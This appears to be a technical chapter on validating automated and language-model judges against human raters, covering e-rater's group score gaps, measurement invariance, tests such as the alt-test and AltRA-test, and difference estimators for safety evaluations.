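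Updates within one model family can also change the labels. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of language models that grade essays. All five updates changed how severe the grades were, and four also clearly changed agreement. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 but fell from 4.5 to 4.6, so a harmless update doesn't guarantee that the next one will also be harmless.

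Tian and colleagues use two checks to find out what has changed. Testing the model on the newest golden-set posts shows whether it handles new kinds of content. Running the same model and prompt on an old, fixed version of the set reveals technical faults or unannounced changes, because the posts and their reference labels stay the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a continuous form of the second check. The judge would regularly score items from a fixed, human-labelled set alongside its ordinary work, and a change in those scores would show that the judge had changed.

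When the policy changes, specialists relabel the golden set under the new rule. Before anyone tests the model against that rule, comparing the old and new labels shows which kinds of posts are now labelled differently.

A fixed set of hard cases may still miss a small rise in false positives on ordinary posts. Running both the old and new models on one of Pinterest's stored daily samples would be more likely to reveal it, and people would need to review only the posts on which the models disagreed.

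## Human and machine scores for different groups of essay writers

A labelling model can agree well with people overall and still judge posts from one country more harshly than posts from another. Educational testers have studied this problem since the 1990s, because a change of scorer that lowers one group's scores by half a point can also keep members of that group out of university. The best-documented case is e-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. ETS has used it alongside human raters for the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school, and for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers.

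E-rater measures features of an essay, such as grammar errors, average word length and the number of structural parts, and adds them up with fixed weights. ETS chooses the weights by regression so that the totals match human scores on a large set of essays as closely as possible.

### Averaging the two scores or only checking one

When ETS brought e-rater into the GRE in 2008, it used the program only to check human raters. Essays receive 1 to 6 points. According to Wendler and Bridgeman's *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (2014), a collection of ETS studies, the human score stands if it is within half a point of e-rater's. Otherwise, a second person scores the essay, and the result is the average of the two human scores. ETS expected to need more than one human score for 41% of "issue" essays, which argue for a position, and 47% of "argument" essays, which assess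 someone else's reasoning.

E-rater's score counts towards the TOEFL result. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the TOEFL Independent and Integrated Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) recommended this as long as e-rater's score was within 1.5 points of the human score on essays giving the writer's own opinion, and within 1 point on essays about a set text and lecture.

Combining human and machine scores is slightly more accurate for the typical writer than using human scores alone. ETS studied 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice, and compared their scores from one sitting with the all-human result from the other. The two were within half a point for 72.9% of people with one human score per essay, 75.5% with a checked human score, 76.6% with two human scores, and 77.7% with one human score plus e-rater's. A person and a program make different random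 mistakes, and averaging their scores cancels some of them.

Averaging can't cancel an error that the program makes across a whole group. Suppose a group's essays deserve a 3, and human raters give them a 2 a quarter of the time, a 3 half the time and a 4 a quarter of the time. If e-rater always gives these essays a 4, averaging one human score with e-rater's raises the group's mean to 3.5. Under the GRE's checking rule, the mean is 3.125. Some of the error remains because a second rater scores the essay when a harsh rater gives it a 2, but not when a generous rater gives it a 4 and so matches e-rater.

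ETS later reconsidered, and in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for combining human and machine scores on the GRE too. *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, from the test-preparation company PrepScholar, describes the current rule as an average of the two scores when they "closely agree". ETS has gone further with the TOEFL. According to its *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026), an AI engine now scores the writing section, and ETS uses human ratings to train and oversee the engine.

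### Which groups gained and lost

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) summarises a study the three first published in 2012. They compared scores from the automated scorer e-rater with those from human raters by gender, ethnicity and country, using about 3,000 essays on 113 issue questions and another 3,000 on 139 argument questions. The average human and machine scores were almost identical for most groups. The large exception was writers from mainland China, whose issue essays averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. On argument essays, African American writers averaged about 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters.

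*Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) investigates the causes of such gaps. An earlier account of this research, in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, gives results for issue essays from 2009 and 2010. The standardized difference in the last column is e-rater's average minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

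| Group | Essays | Human average | e-rater average | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| Asian | 8,746 | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |

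ETS investigates a group when the difference between its human and e-rater scores exceeds 0.10 in either direction. On issue essays, the difference exceeded 0.10 only for writers from mainland China. On argument essays, e-rater's scores were too high by this standard for writers from mainland China and too low for writers from Taiwan and for African Americans.

These group differences don't show up in the overall averages. In an evaluation of more than 750,000 GRE essays from 2006 and 2007, the average standardized difference was 0.01 for issue essays and 0.02 for argument essays, although it reached 0.60 for China and 0.18, in the other direction, for African Americans. The near-zero average largely results from how ETS builds e-rater. Regression sets the program's average equal to the human average, so if it scores some writers higher than people do, it must score others lower. In the table,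 e-rater gives the Chinese essays about 1,800 more points in total than people do and the essays by white writers about 1,700 fewer. That adds almost half a point to each Chinese essay on average, but takes only 0.03 points from each essay by a white writer, which is too little to notice.

Correlation is also a poor safeguard against a shift in one group's scores. Adding 0.45 points to the score of every Chinese essay would leave the correlation within that group unchanged, and would barely change the overall correlation, because these essays make up only 4% of the sample. On issue essays, Bridgeman and colleagues found that e-rater's scores correlated more closely with a human rater's than a second human rater's did, in every gender and ethnic group they examined. This finding concerns how the raters ranked the essays, not how many points they gave.

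### Why the judges differed

Ramineni and Williamson conclude that people appeared to apply conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. A person may decide that an essay that ignores the question can't score above a 3, however fluent it is. In a weighted sum, length and vocabulary can make up for almost any weakness. Issue essays from China were longer than average and had more sophisticated words and higher organization scores, but also more language errors. Experts who rescored 403 of the most discrepant essays thought e-rater was too lenient on language errors and gave too much credit for length.

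Bridgeman and colleagues suspect that coaching schools in mainland China teach students to memorise long passages of generic, grammatical text, which human raters mark down as off-topic. They note that writers from Taiwan, who share the language, showed no such gap between human and machine scores. They also argue that memorised text is harder to fit into an argument essay, which would explain why the gap was smaller for those essays. This last claim is doubtful, because an ETS report quoted in TOEFL Resources' blog post *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four* describes raters finding such text in Chinese essays "particularly for argument".

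A gap between human and machine scores doesn't show which are wrong, and Ramineni and Williamson left open whether the fault lay with e-rater, the human raters or both. For memorised text, the human scores are easier to defend because the exam is meant to test the candidate's own writing. For African American candidates, it is harder to tell which scores are wrong without outside evidence, such as later grades in courses that require writing.

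### What equivalence requires

Write Y for the score an essay receives, θ for its true quality, m for the mode and g for the writer's group. Measurement equivalence holds if

$$E[Y \mid \theta, m, g] = E[Y \mid \theta]$$

for every quality, mode and group. Once the quality is known, learning who judged the essay or who wrote it should not change the expected score.

This means that the modes must agree within each group, and each mode must treat the groups equally. A program that perfectly copies biased human raters meets the first requirement but fails the second. Subtracting a single number corrects the mode effect only if the effect is the same in every group. With e-rater the effect differed between groups, so subtracting the overall gap of 0.01 would have left the gap for the Chinese group almost unchanged.

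True quality is invisible, so researchers infer it from several scores for the same essay, for example on organization, evidence and grammar. A factor model treats each of these as a reflection of one underlying quality:

$$x_{jg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\theta + \varepsilon_{jg}$$

Here x is the score on criterion j in group g. The loading λ is the number of points by which the score rises when quality, θ, rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected score when θ is zero, and ε is random error. Researchers can use the same model to compare modes by letting g stand for the kind of judge. They then test three levels of equivalence, each stricter than the last.

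| Level | What has to match | What an analyst may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure ("configural") | Which criteria reflect which quality | No numbers, only whether the judges score the same kind of thing |
| Same loadings ("metric") | Also λ | Changes, such as whether a writing course helped one group more than another |
| Same intercepts ("scalar") | Also τ | Average scores |

With equal loadings, a one-point difference in score reflects the same difference in quality in every group, but the groups' starting points may differ. Different starting points affect comparisons between groups but not comparisons of a group with its own earlier scores. To test a level of invariance, the analyst fits the model with and without the extra constraint and checks whether the constraint makes the fit clearly worse. In a very large sample, even trivial differences will be statistically significant,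 so the size of the misfit matters more than the p-value.

Equivalence often holds only in part. Suppose all the loadings match, and so do the intercepts for organization and evidence, but one judge is harsher on the grammar of non-native writers. The analyst can let the grammar intercept differ between groups and compare averages using the other two criteria. At least two criteria have to match, because a single one can't be checked against another. Also reporting the comparison with grammar treated as equal shows readers how much the result depends on this choice. If no intercepts match, only changes are comparable, and if the loadings don't match either, each group needs a separate analysis.

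If a judge takes half a point off every criterion for one group, a factor model attributes the lower scores to worse writing. Having people and the program score the same essays can reveal a uniform shift between human and machine scores, because the quality of the writing is the same for both, but it can't reveal a bias that both share.

### Testing a single rating

Many datasets hold only one overall score per item. Testers then look for differential functioning, which means that people of equal ability from different groups get different expected scores on the same task. They match people on some other measure of ability, M, and fit

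$$Y = a + bM + cG + d\,(M \times G)$$

where G is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If c and d are both zero, the task treats matched people alike. If only c differs from zero, one group gains by the same amount at every level of ability. If d differs from zero, the advantage depends on ability. ETS runs tests of this kind on its multiple-choice questions, sorts the results into negligible, intermediate and large, and removes questions in the last class.

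Essays rarely come with a good measure for matching writers of equal skill. In Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, Frédéric Robin of ETS explains that the only other essay in the GRE was too unreliable to match people on by itself. The GRE has had only one essay since September 2023, according to ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025). Matching on an unreliable measure adds bias as well as noise. Among people with the same score on it, members of the group with the higher average tend to be slightly more skilled, so a fair judge will appear to favor them.

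Double labelling avoids the matching problem because the human and the machine score the same essays. The analyst tests whether the average difference between machine and human scores varies by group, which shows how switching judges would change each group's average score.

Another option is a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity while accounting for the difficulty of the question and the ability of the student. *Application of an Automated Essay Scoring engine to English writing assessment* used this model to place 19 human raters and a scoring program on the same scale, and found the program's grades equivalent to the human ones. Testing fairness between groups requires an extra term for each pairing of rater and group, because a program with average severity overall can still be lenient with some groups and strict with others.

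### Language models as essay scorers

Newer scorers show group differences too, though not always in the same direction as e-rater's. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 on 480 essays and tested it on 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages. The model put 77.8% of essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as ETS, and 99.98% in the same or a neighbouring band. The second figure is much weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because with three bands the model can miss only by confusing low with high.

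Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages. Gayed found that the mix of training essays did not account for this. But three bands match writers only coarsely. If speakers of European languages write better English on average, they will tend to be nearer the top of each band, and even an unbiased model would give them higher scores. Matching writers on finer human scores would show how much of the difference remains.

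Another study, *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), had OpenAI's GPT-4o score essays from a set of more than 25,000 and guess the writers' demographics. The model could often tell whether a writer was a native speaker, and its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it guessed correctly. It may be biased against writers it recognises as non-native. A simpler possibility is that essays with many unusual errors are both easier to identify as non-native and harder to score. Giving the model the same essay with different stated backgrounds would help to distinguish between these explanations.

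ETS has also tested GPT-4o on more than 13,000 school essays. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, the model scored them almost a point lower than people did, and the gap was especially large for Asian American students. E-rater, by contrast, had scored Asian writers on the GRE slightly higher than people did. Switching from one automated scorer to another can therefore turn a group's advantage into a disadvantage.

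The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes how Texas used a scoring engine to grade its state reading and writing tests in 2024 and sent answers to people when the engine had low confidence. The agency judged the results accurate and fair. But if such an engine has low confidence more often for one group's answers, people will score more of that group's answers, which adds a selection effect to any comparison of final scores.

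### The same test for safety labels

For safety labels, the group can be the language of a post, its topic or the AI model that produced it. The equation for a judge's measured rate already has the form of a factor model. For group g it reads

$$m_g = f_g + (s_g - f_g)\,\pi_g$$

The false positive rate f is the intercept, and s − f is the loading. If s − f is the same in two languages, an analyst can compare how much prevalence fell in each, even if f differs between them, provided f and s − f stay constant over time within each language. To tell which language has more violations, the analyst also needs f to be the same in both.

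In the following invented example, people and a classifier both label 10,000 random posts in each of two languages.

| | English | Hindi | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by people | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Flagged only by the classifier | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Flagged only by people | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Mode effect, percentage points | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0.0 |

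The mode effects for English and Hindi differ by 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.14, which is far more than chance can explain. Their average is exactly zero, with a standard error of 0.07 points, so a team that checked only the average would feel safe replacing human raters with the classifier. Its dashboard would then show violations falling by a fifth in English and rising by a fifth in Hindi.

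Even the combined figures would stop matching if the share of Hindi posts changed. If it grew from 50% to 70%, the classifier's overall rate would rise from 3.0% to 3.24%, while the human raters' would stay at 3.0%. Reading the 100 disputed Hindi posts would show whether the classifier or the human raters were wrong.

ETS's limit of 0.10 standard deviations would not have caught this problem. When 3% of posts are violations, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no label is about 17 percentage points, so a gap of 0.6 points is only 0.035 standard deviations. For rare violations it makes more sense to set the limit as a share of the measured rate, and to set it before seeing the results.

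Each group also needs enough labels of its own. With disagreement on 1% of posts, as in the table, a platform needs about 2,200 double-labelled posts per language for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.6-point effect. A platform that tests 40 languages should expect about two false alarms at the usual 5% significance level, and can check a suspicious result on a new sample.

If only some languages pass, the team can use the classifier's labels alongside human ones in those languages. In the rest, it can keep using human raters or apply a separate correction. When the groups are AI models, their replies should come from the same prompts. Otherwise the judge may appear biased against a model that received more dangerous questions. Even with the same prompts, the team needs human labels for every model it compares, because Fiedler's biology example showed that error rates from one model's answers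 can put the wrong model first.

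## Tests of whether a language model can replace a human annotator

Before replacing human raters with a language model, a team usually has both label a sample and reports a correlation or a percentage of agreement, but neither number can justify the replacement. Since 2025, researchers have proposed formal tests that compare the model with an individual human rater, whom they usually call an annotator.

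### High scores for unsuitable judges

The essay scores showed that correlation can be high even when one judge consistently scores higher than the other. For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues had three people with psychiatric training and four language models rate chatbot replies to mental health questions from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. They averaged the ratings for each of nine chatbots and calculated two versions of the intraclass correlation. A constant difference between judges lowers the "absolute agreement" version but not the "consistency" version.

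GPT-4o's empathy ratings had a consistency of 0.84 with the experts' ratings but an absolute agreement of 0.29. The model ranked the chatbots much as the experts did but scored them 0.82 points higher on average. Replacing the experts with GPT-4o would therefore have raised the scores almost as much as replacing the least empathetic chatbot with the most empathetic one, which the experts rated 0.98 points higher.

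Raw agreement has the same weakness as plain accuracy when violations are rare. In the running example, the classifier agrees with a human rater on 98.6% of items, and a judge that labels everything harmless does so on 99.0%. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the share of label pairs that disagree, and D_e is the share expected if the labels were shuffled at random among the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that labels everything harmless gets an alpha of about 0 with the human rater, and the classifier gets 0.49. Whether 0.49 is good enough depends on how well people agree with each other, and two human raters in this example would reach only 0.64.

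### Leaving one person out

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built the comparison with people into a procedure they call the alt-test. The model and at least three people label a random sample, typically of 50 to 100 items. The analyst then takes these steps:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the person set aside.
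2. Calculate p_M, the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as that person does, and p_H, the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether p_M is greater than p_H − ε. The margin ε allows for the model's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Pass the model if it beats at least half of the people.

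Suppose two raters label a post a violation, a third labels it harmless, and the model labels it a violation. If we set aside the third rater, the model agrees with both remaining raters and the third rater agrees with neither, so the model wins. If we instead set aside one of the first two, the model and that rater each agree with one of the two remaining raters, so they tie.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. The table gives the results when the prompt contained no examples.

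| What people judged | Annotators | Margin ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How two words are related | 8 crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| Which of two chatbots did better | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing of climate news | 4 trained annotators | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
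| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Quality of news summaries | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 trained annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 students | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

The models passed in 25 of 56 pairings. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt let two of the models pass on the summaries as well.

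Whether a model passes often depends on the margin. Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four of the models, which passed on almost every dataset when it was above 0.3 and failed on everything except the restaurant star ratings when it was below 0.05. The recommended margin is largest for experts because their time costs the most, so a model can be clearly worse than an expert and still pass. For safety labels, the harm from a wrong label may far outweigh the expense of an hour of an expert's time, so there is reason to use a smaller margin.

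### Ties when one label dominates

Calderon and colleagues admit that a model that always gives the most common score can pass. In the summary dataset, the experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency with the source article, and the Mistral model gave 97% a 5. Mistral's scores correlated only 0.10 with the experts', yet it beat all three experts on this attribute. The other five models had correlations between 0.52 and 0.62 but beat none of the experts, because they gave 5s much less often.

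The problem is worse when violations are rare. In the running example, a judge that labels everything harmless ties with a human rater on 99% of items. On the other 1%, the rater does better slightly more often than the judge, for an overall lead of about 0.3 percentage points. Even the smallest recommended margin allows the rater a lead of 10 points, so a judge that never finds a violation passes the test easily.

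Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting items so that each label category counts equally. This fixes the bias but needs a much larger sample. If 100 random posts include one violation, that post counts for as much as the other 99 together, and by their formula the effective sample size falls to about four.

### Showing that two judges are equivalent

An ordinary significance test that finds "no significant difference" does not prove that two judges are interchangeable, though it is commonly treated as proof. The test starts from the assumption that the judges are the same, and a small sample rarely contains enough evidence to reject it. Suppose a person and the running example's classifier both label 500 random posts. They would disagree on about seven, and the classifier alone would flag about six of those. A six-to-one split could easily be chance (p = 0.125), so the difference is not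 significant, even though the classifier actually flags almost twice as many posts as the person.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference δ is at least as large as a stated margin Δ:

$$H_0:\ \delta \le -\Delta \ \text{ or } \ \delta \ge \Delta$$

The analyst runs two one-sided tests, one against each half of this statement, and the model passes only if both succeed. A small sample now makes the model less likely to pass instead of more likely. With a margin of 0.2 percentage points in the measured rate, even a model with the same error rates as a human rater would need about 15,000 double-labelled posts for an 80% chance of passing.

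He, Leng and colleagues (2025) apply this test to Krippendorff's alpha in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* They calculate alpha for a group of people, then replace each person in turn with the model and recalculate. To estimate how much alpha varies by chance, they repeat both calculations on the same random resamples of the items (paired bootstrapping). The change in alpha must stay within the margin, which is a chosen fraction of the gap in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items.

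GPT-4o mini was tested on 100 film ratings from MovieLens and 100 political statements from PolitiFact, which crowd workers had rated for truthfulness. The model passes only if both p-values are below 0.05, so the table shows the larger one.

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, model replaces one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, random labels replace one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
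| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed on films and failed on political statements. He and colleagues conclude that models are better substitutes for judging preferences than for checking facts. They may be right, but failing an equivalence test doesn't show that two judges differ. Alpha changed by only 0.002 on PolitiFact, but the margin had a standard deviation of 0.030 across repetitions. It was probably close to zero in some of them, when hardly anyone could have passed.

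On PolitiFact, random labels came closer to passing the test than the model's labels did. Each group had 43 people, so replacing one of them hardly changes alpha, however the replacement labels the items. The labels themselves are better evidence of a difference, because the model avoided "true" and "false" and stayed near the middle of the scale, which barely affected alpha.

The p-values are also doubtful because the tests treat resamples as observations. On MovieLens, the p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples rose, even though the number of human ratings stayed the same.

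### Allowing the model to be better

An equivalence test also fails a model that agrees with people better than they agree with each other. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, therefore use a one-sided "non-inferiority" test, as the alt-test does. They repeatedly resample the items, draw three human labels for each, and replace one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if, in at least 95% of resamples, alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement:

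$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}} > \alpha_{\text{human}} - 0.1\,(1-\alpha_{\text{human}})$$

The three labels can come from different people for each item. This suits content moderation, where no fixed group of people labels everything.

With enough data, this test rejects the judge that labels everything harmless. Three human raters in the running example have an alpha of 0.64, so the test allows alpha to fall by about 0.04. Replacing one of them with that judge lowers alpha to 0.32.

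Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including some from 2026, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings with a standard prompt and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The second figure is probably somewhat high, because trying up to five prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass. The results depended mainly on the task. Every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasion or hate speech.

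Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on one dataset of photographs, because the correct labels were known. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test is less informative when human annotators barely agree. In simulations, a model that chose labels at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2, which the PolitiFact ratings do not reach.

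### Results that depend on what is judged

A model may be a good substitute for human annotators on one attribute of an item and a poor one on another. In the skin lesion dataset, all four models passed the alt-test on the two color-related features, but none passed on asymmetry or irregular borders. In the dataset of replies to queer teenagers, five of six models passed on sensitivity, but only two passed on the safety of the advice.

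The mental health ratings vary in the same way. Each range in the last two columns covers the four models that acted as judges.

| Attribute | Experts' average scores, worst to best chatbot | Model score minus expert score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.07 to 4.51 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Informativeness | 3.32 to 4.76 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Empathy | 3.62 to 4.60 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
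| Safety | 4.46 to 4.96 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26 to 0.69 |

A team may be able to correct the models' generous scores for guidance by subtracting the average gap, because the models ranked the chatbots reliably. On safety, the models' scores were close to the experts' on average, but the models' rankings were unreliable. The estimates are very uncertain because there were only nine chatbots. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's consistency on safety runs from 0.12 to 0.86.

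Part of the problem is that the experts gave every chatbot a high safety score. Consistency depends on how large the differences between chatbots are relative to the judges' errors, so when the chatbots hardly differ, even small errors can change their ranking. For all four models, the average squared error was lower on safety than on any other attribute. A team that looked only at that error would have automated safety ratings first, which Badawi and colleagues advise against.

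The gap between human and model scores on safety was much larger in a study of customer service agents that talk to callers. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 conversations. One safety metric was the share of irreversible actions, such as changing a customer's plan, that the agent took only after explicit confirmation. For the telecom conversations, the main human score was 99%, compared with 20% from GPT-4.1 and 19% from GPT-5. The scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns were much closer, at 0.88 from humans, 0.96 from GPT-4.1 and 0.99 from GPT-5.

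All three human annotators gave telecom scores of at least 79% in every set-up, so the safety gap doesn't depend on one unusual annotator. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models misread cases in which the agent passed a risky request to a human colleague. Passing the request on is the safe choice, but a model may count it as an unfinished task.

The paper also describes people as "stricter on safety", but by its own definitions a higher score means safer conduct, so the models were stricter. In the mental health study, by contrast, the models were more lenient on safety than the experts.

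For the retail conversations, Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between human and GPT-4.1 scores and suggest that rescaling the model's scores may be enough. They calculated this correlation across the averages of ten metrics, not across conversations, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that people and the model agreed on any particular conversation. One metric, the number of turns an agent needs to recover from an error, has far larger values than the rest. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.70.

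### What a pass permits

Passing a test supports using that version of the model, with that prompt, in place of a typical annotator on the same task and kind of items. Calderon and colleagues recommend a separate test for each domain. Groups of people may need separate tests too. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators, but three of the four failed when compared only with Latinx annotators.

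Matching one annotator is a lower standard than matching a panel, so a platform that now uses majority votes would get worse labels from a model that is only as good as one rater. None of these tests can detect mistakes that the model shares with the people it is compared with.

A model can also pass while finding rare violations less often than people do. In the running example, a human rater catches 80% of violations. Replacing one of three raters with a model that catches only 60%, but never flags a harmless item, lowers alpha from 0.64 to 0.61. This drop is within the margin, so with enough data the model passes the AltRA test. If the model took over all the labelling, the measured violation rate would fall from 1.00% to 0.60% with no change in what people post.

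A model that is more accurate than people can also disrupt a series. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a perfect model would give a rate of 0.10%, while a single human rater gives 0.28%. The model would pass a non-inferiority test, but switching to it would immediately cut the published rate by almost two-thirds. Joining the model's labels to older human ones therefore requires either an equivalence test on the measured rate or a parallel run to estimate the break.

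Testing for equal sensitivity takes far more data than the AltRA test, for which 100 or so items are often enough. At a prevalence of 1%, 100 random posts contain about one violation. If the model and a human rater both catch 80% of violations, the test needs about 1,100 violations to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 5 percentage points of each other. Finding that many in a random sample would mean labelling about 110,000 posts. Sampling risky posts more heavily and weighting the results, as Pinterest does, would reduce that number considerably, but experts would still have to decide which posts are true violations.

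## Safety evaluations scored by a model judge and a human subsample

To measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, researchers send it thousands of prompts designed to provoke them and count the harmful outputs. Expert review of every output would be slow and expensive, so a model judge usually labels them all and people label a few hundred. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, says researchers typically use the human labels only to show that the judge agrees well enough with people, then discard them and report the judge's figures. This wastes the best data in the study, because human labels on a random subsample can correct the judge's overall rate, even if the judge hasn't passed a test of whether it can replace human raters.

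### The difference estimator

For each output, let J be 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 if not, and let H be the same for a human rater. The target is E[H], the share of outputs that people would label harmful if they read them all. It equals the judge's rate plus the average difference between human and judge labels:

$$E[H] = E[J] + E[H - J]$$

The judge's labels on all N outputs estimate the first term, and the n outputs with both labels estimate the second. Adding them gives the difference estimator:

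$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j - J_j)$$

If the judge flags 6% of all outputs, and in the subsample it flags 1.8 percentage points more than people do, the estimate is 4.2%. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't require estimating the judge's sensitivity or false positive rate. As long as people label a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, though a bad judge makes it less precise.

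How much less depends on the disagreements. H − J is −1 when only the judge flags an output, +1 when only the person does, and 0 when they agree. If b is the share that only the judge flags and c the share that only people flag, the average of H − J is c − b and the average of its square is b + c. With m for the judge's overall rate, the variance of the estimate is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{m(1-m)}{N} + \frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}$$

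Judge labels are cheap, so N can be large, which makes the first term small. The second term shrinks only with more human labels or fewer disagreements.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended this idea to other quantities, such as quantiles and regression coefficients. Researchers who evaluate language models now mostly know the difference estimator as prediction-powered inference.

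### Two judges that report the same rate

In this invented example, two model judges each label the same 10,000 outputs, and each flags 6% of them. People also label a random sample of 500 of these outputs. The human rate differs between the columns to show how much the result can depend on disagreement.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Flagged only by the judge | 3.0% | 0.5% |
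| Flagged only by people | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Corrected estimate | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Standard error, 500 human labels alone | 0.90 points | 1.05 points |
| Standard error, difference estimator | 0.94 points | 0.47 points |
| Standard error, with the best weight | 0.74 points | 0.44 points |

With Judge A, the difference estimator is no better than ignoring the judge and counting the violations among the 500 human labels. People disagree with Judge A on 4.2% of outputs and flag 4.2% of outputs themselves, so the correction is about as noisy as the rate estimated from the human labels alone. With Judge B, the estimator is about as precise with 500 human labels as a simple count would be with 2,500. We can't tell which judge is useful from the judges' own figures.

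The variance formula treats its two terms as independent, but the 500 outputs are among the 10,000, so the standard errors are slightly smaller, at 0.91 and 0.45 points. A more serious problem is that with a good judge, there are few disagreements to count. Human raters should find only about four among 500 outputs labelled by Judge B, and there is a 2% chance that they find none, in which case the formula would treat the correction as exact.

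*PPI++* (2023) improves the estimator by giving the judge a weight λ between the human-only estimate and the difference estimate:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\hat\theta + (1-\lambda)\,\bar H$$

Here H̄ is the share of the 500 outputs that people flagged. The weight that minimises the variance is about 0.46 for Judge A and 0.87 for Judge B. With that weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone, and even Judge A improves the precision a little.

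### How much human labelling a judge can save

The number of human labels a judge can save is limited by ρ, the correlation between its labels and the human ones. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when people label a uniform random sample, no unbiased method can use n human labels to get a more precise estimate than n / (1 − ρ²) human labels would give alone, even with unlimited judge labels. For Judge A, ρ² is 0.33, so each human label can count for at most 1.5. For Judge B, ρ² is 0.86 and the limit is about 7.

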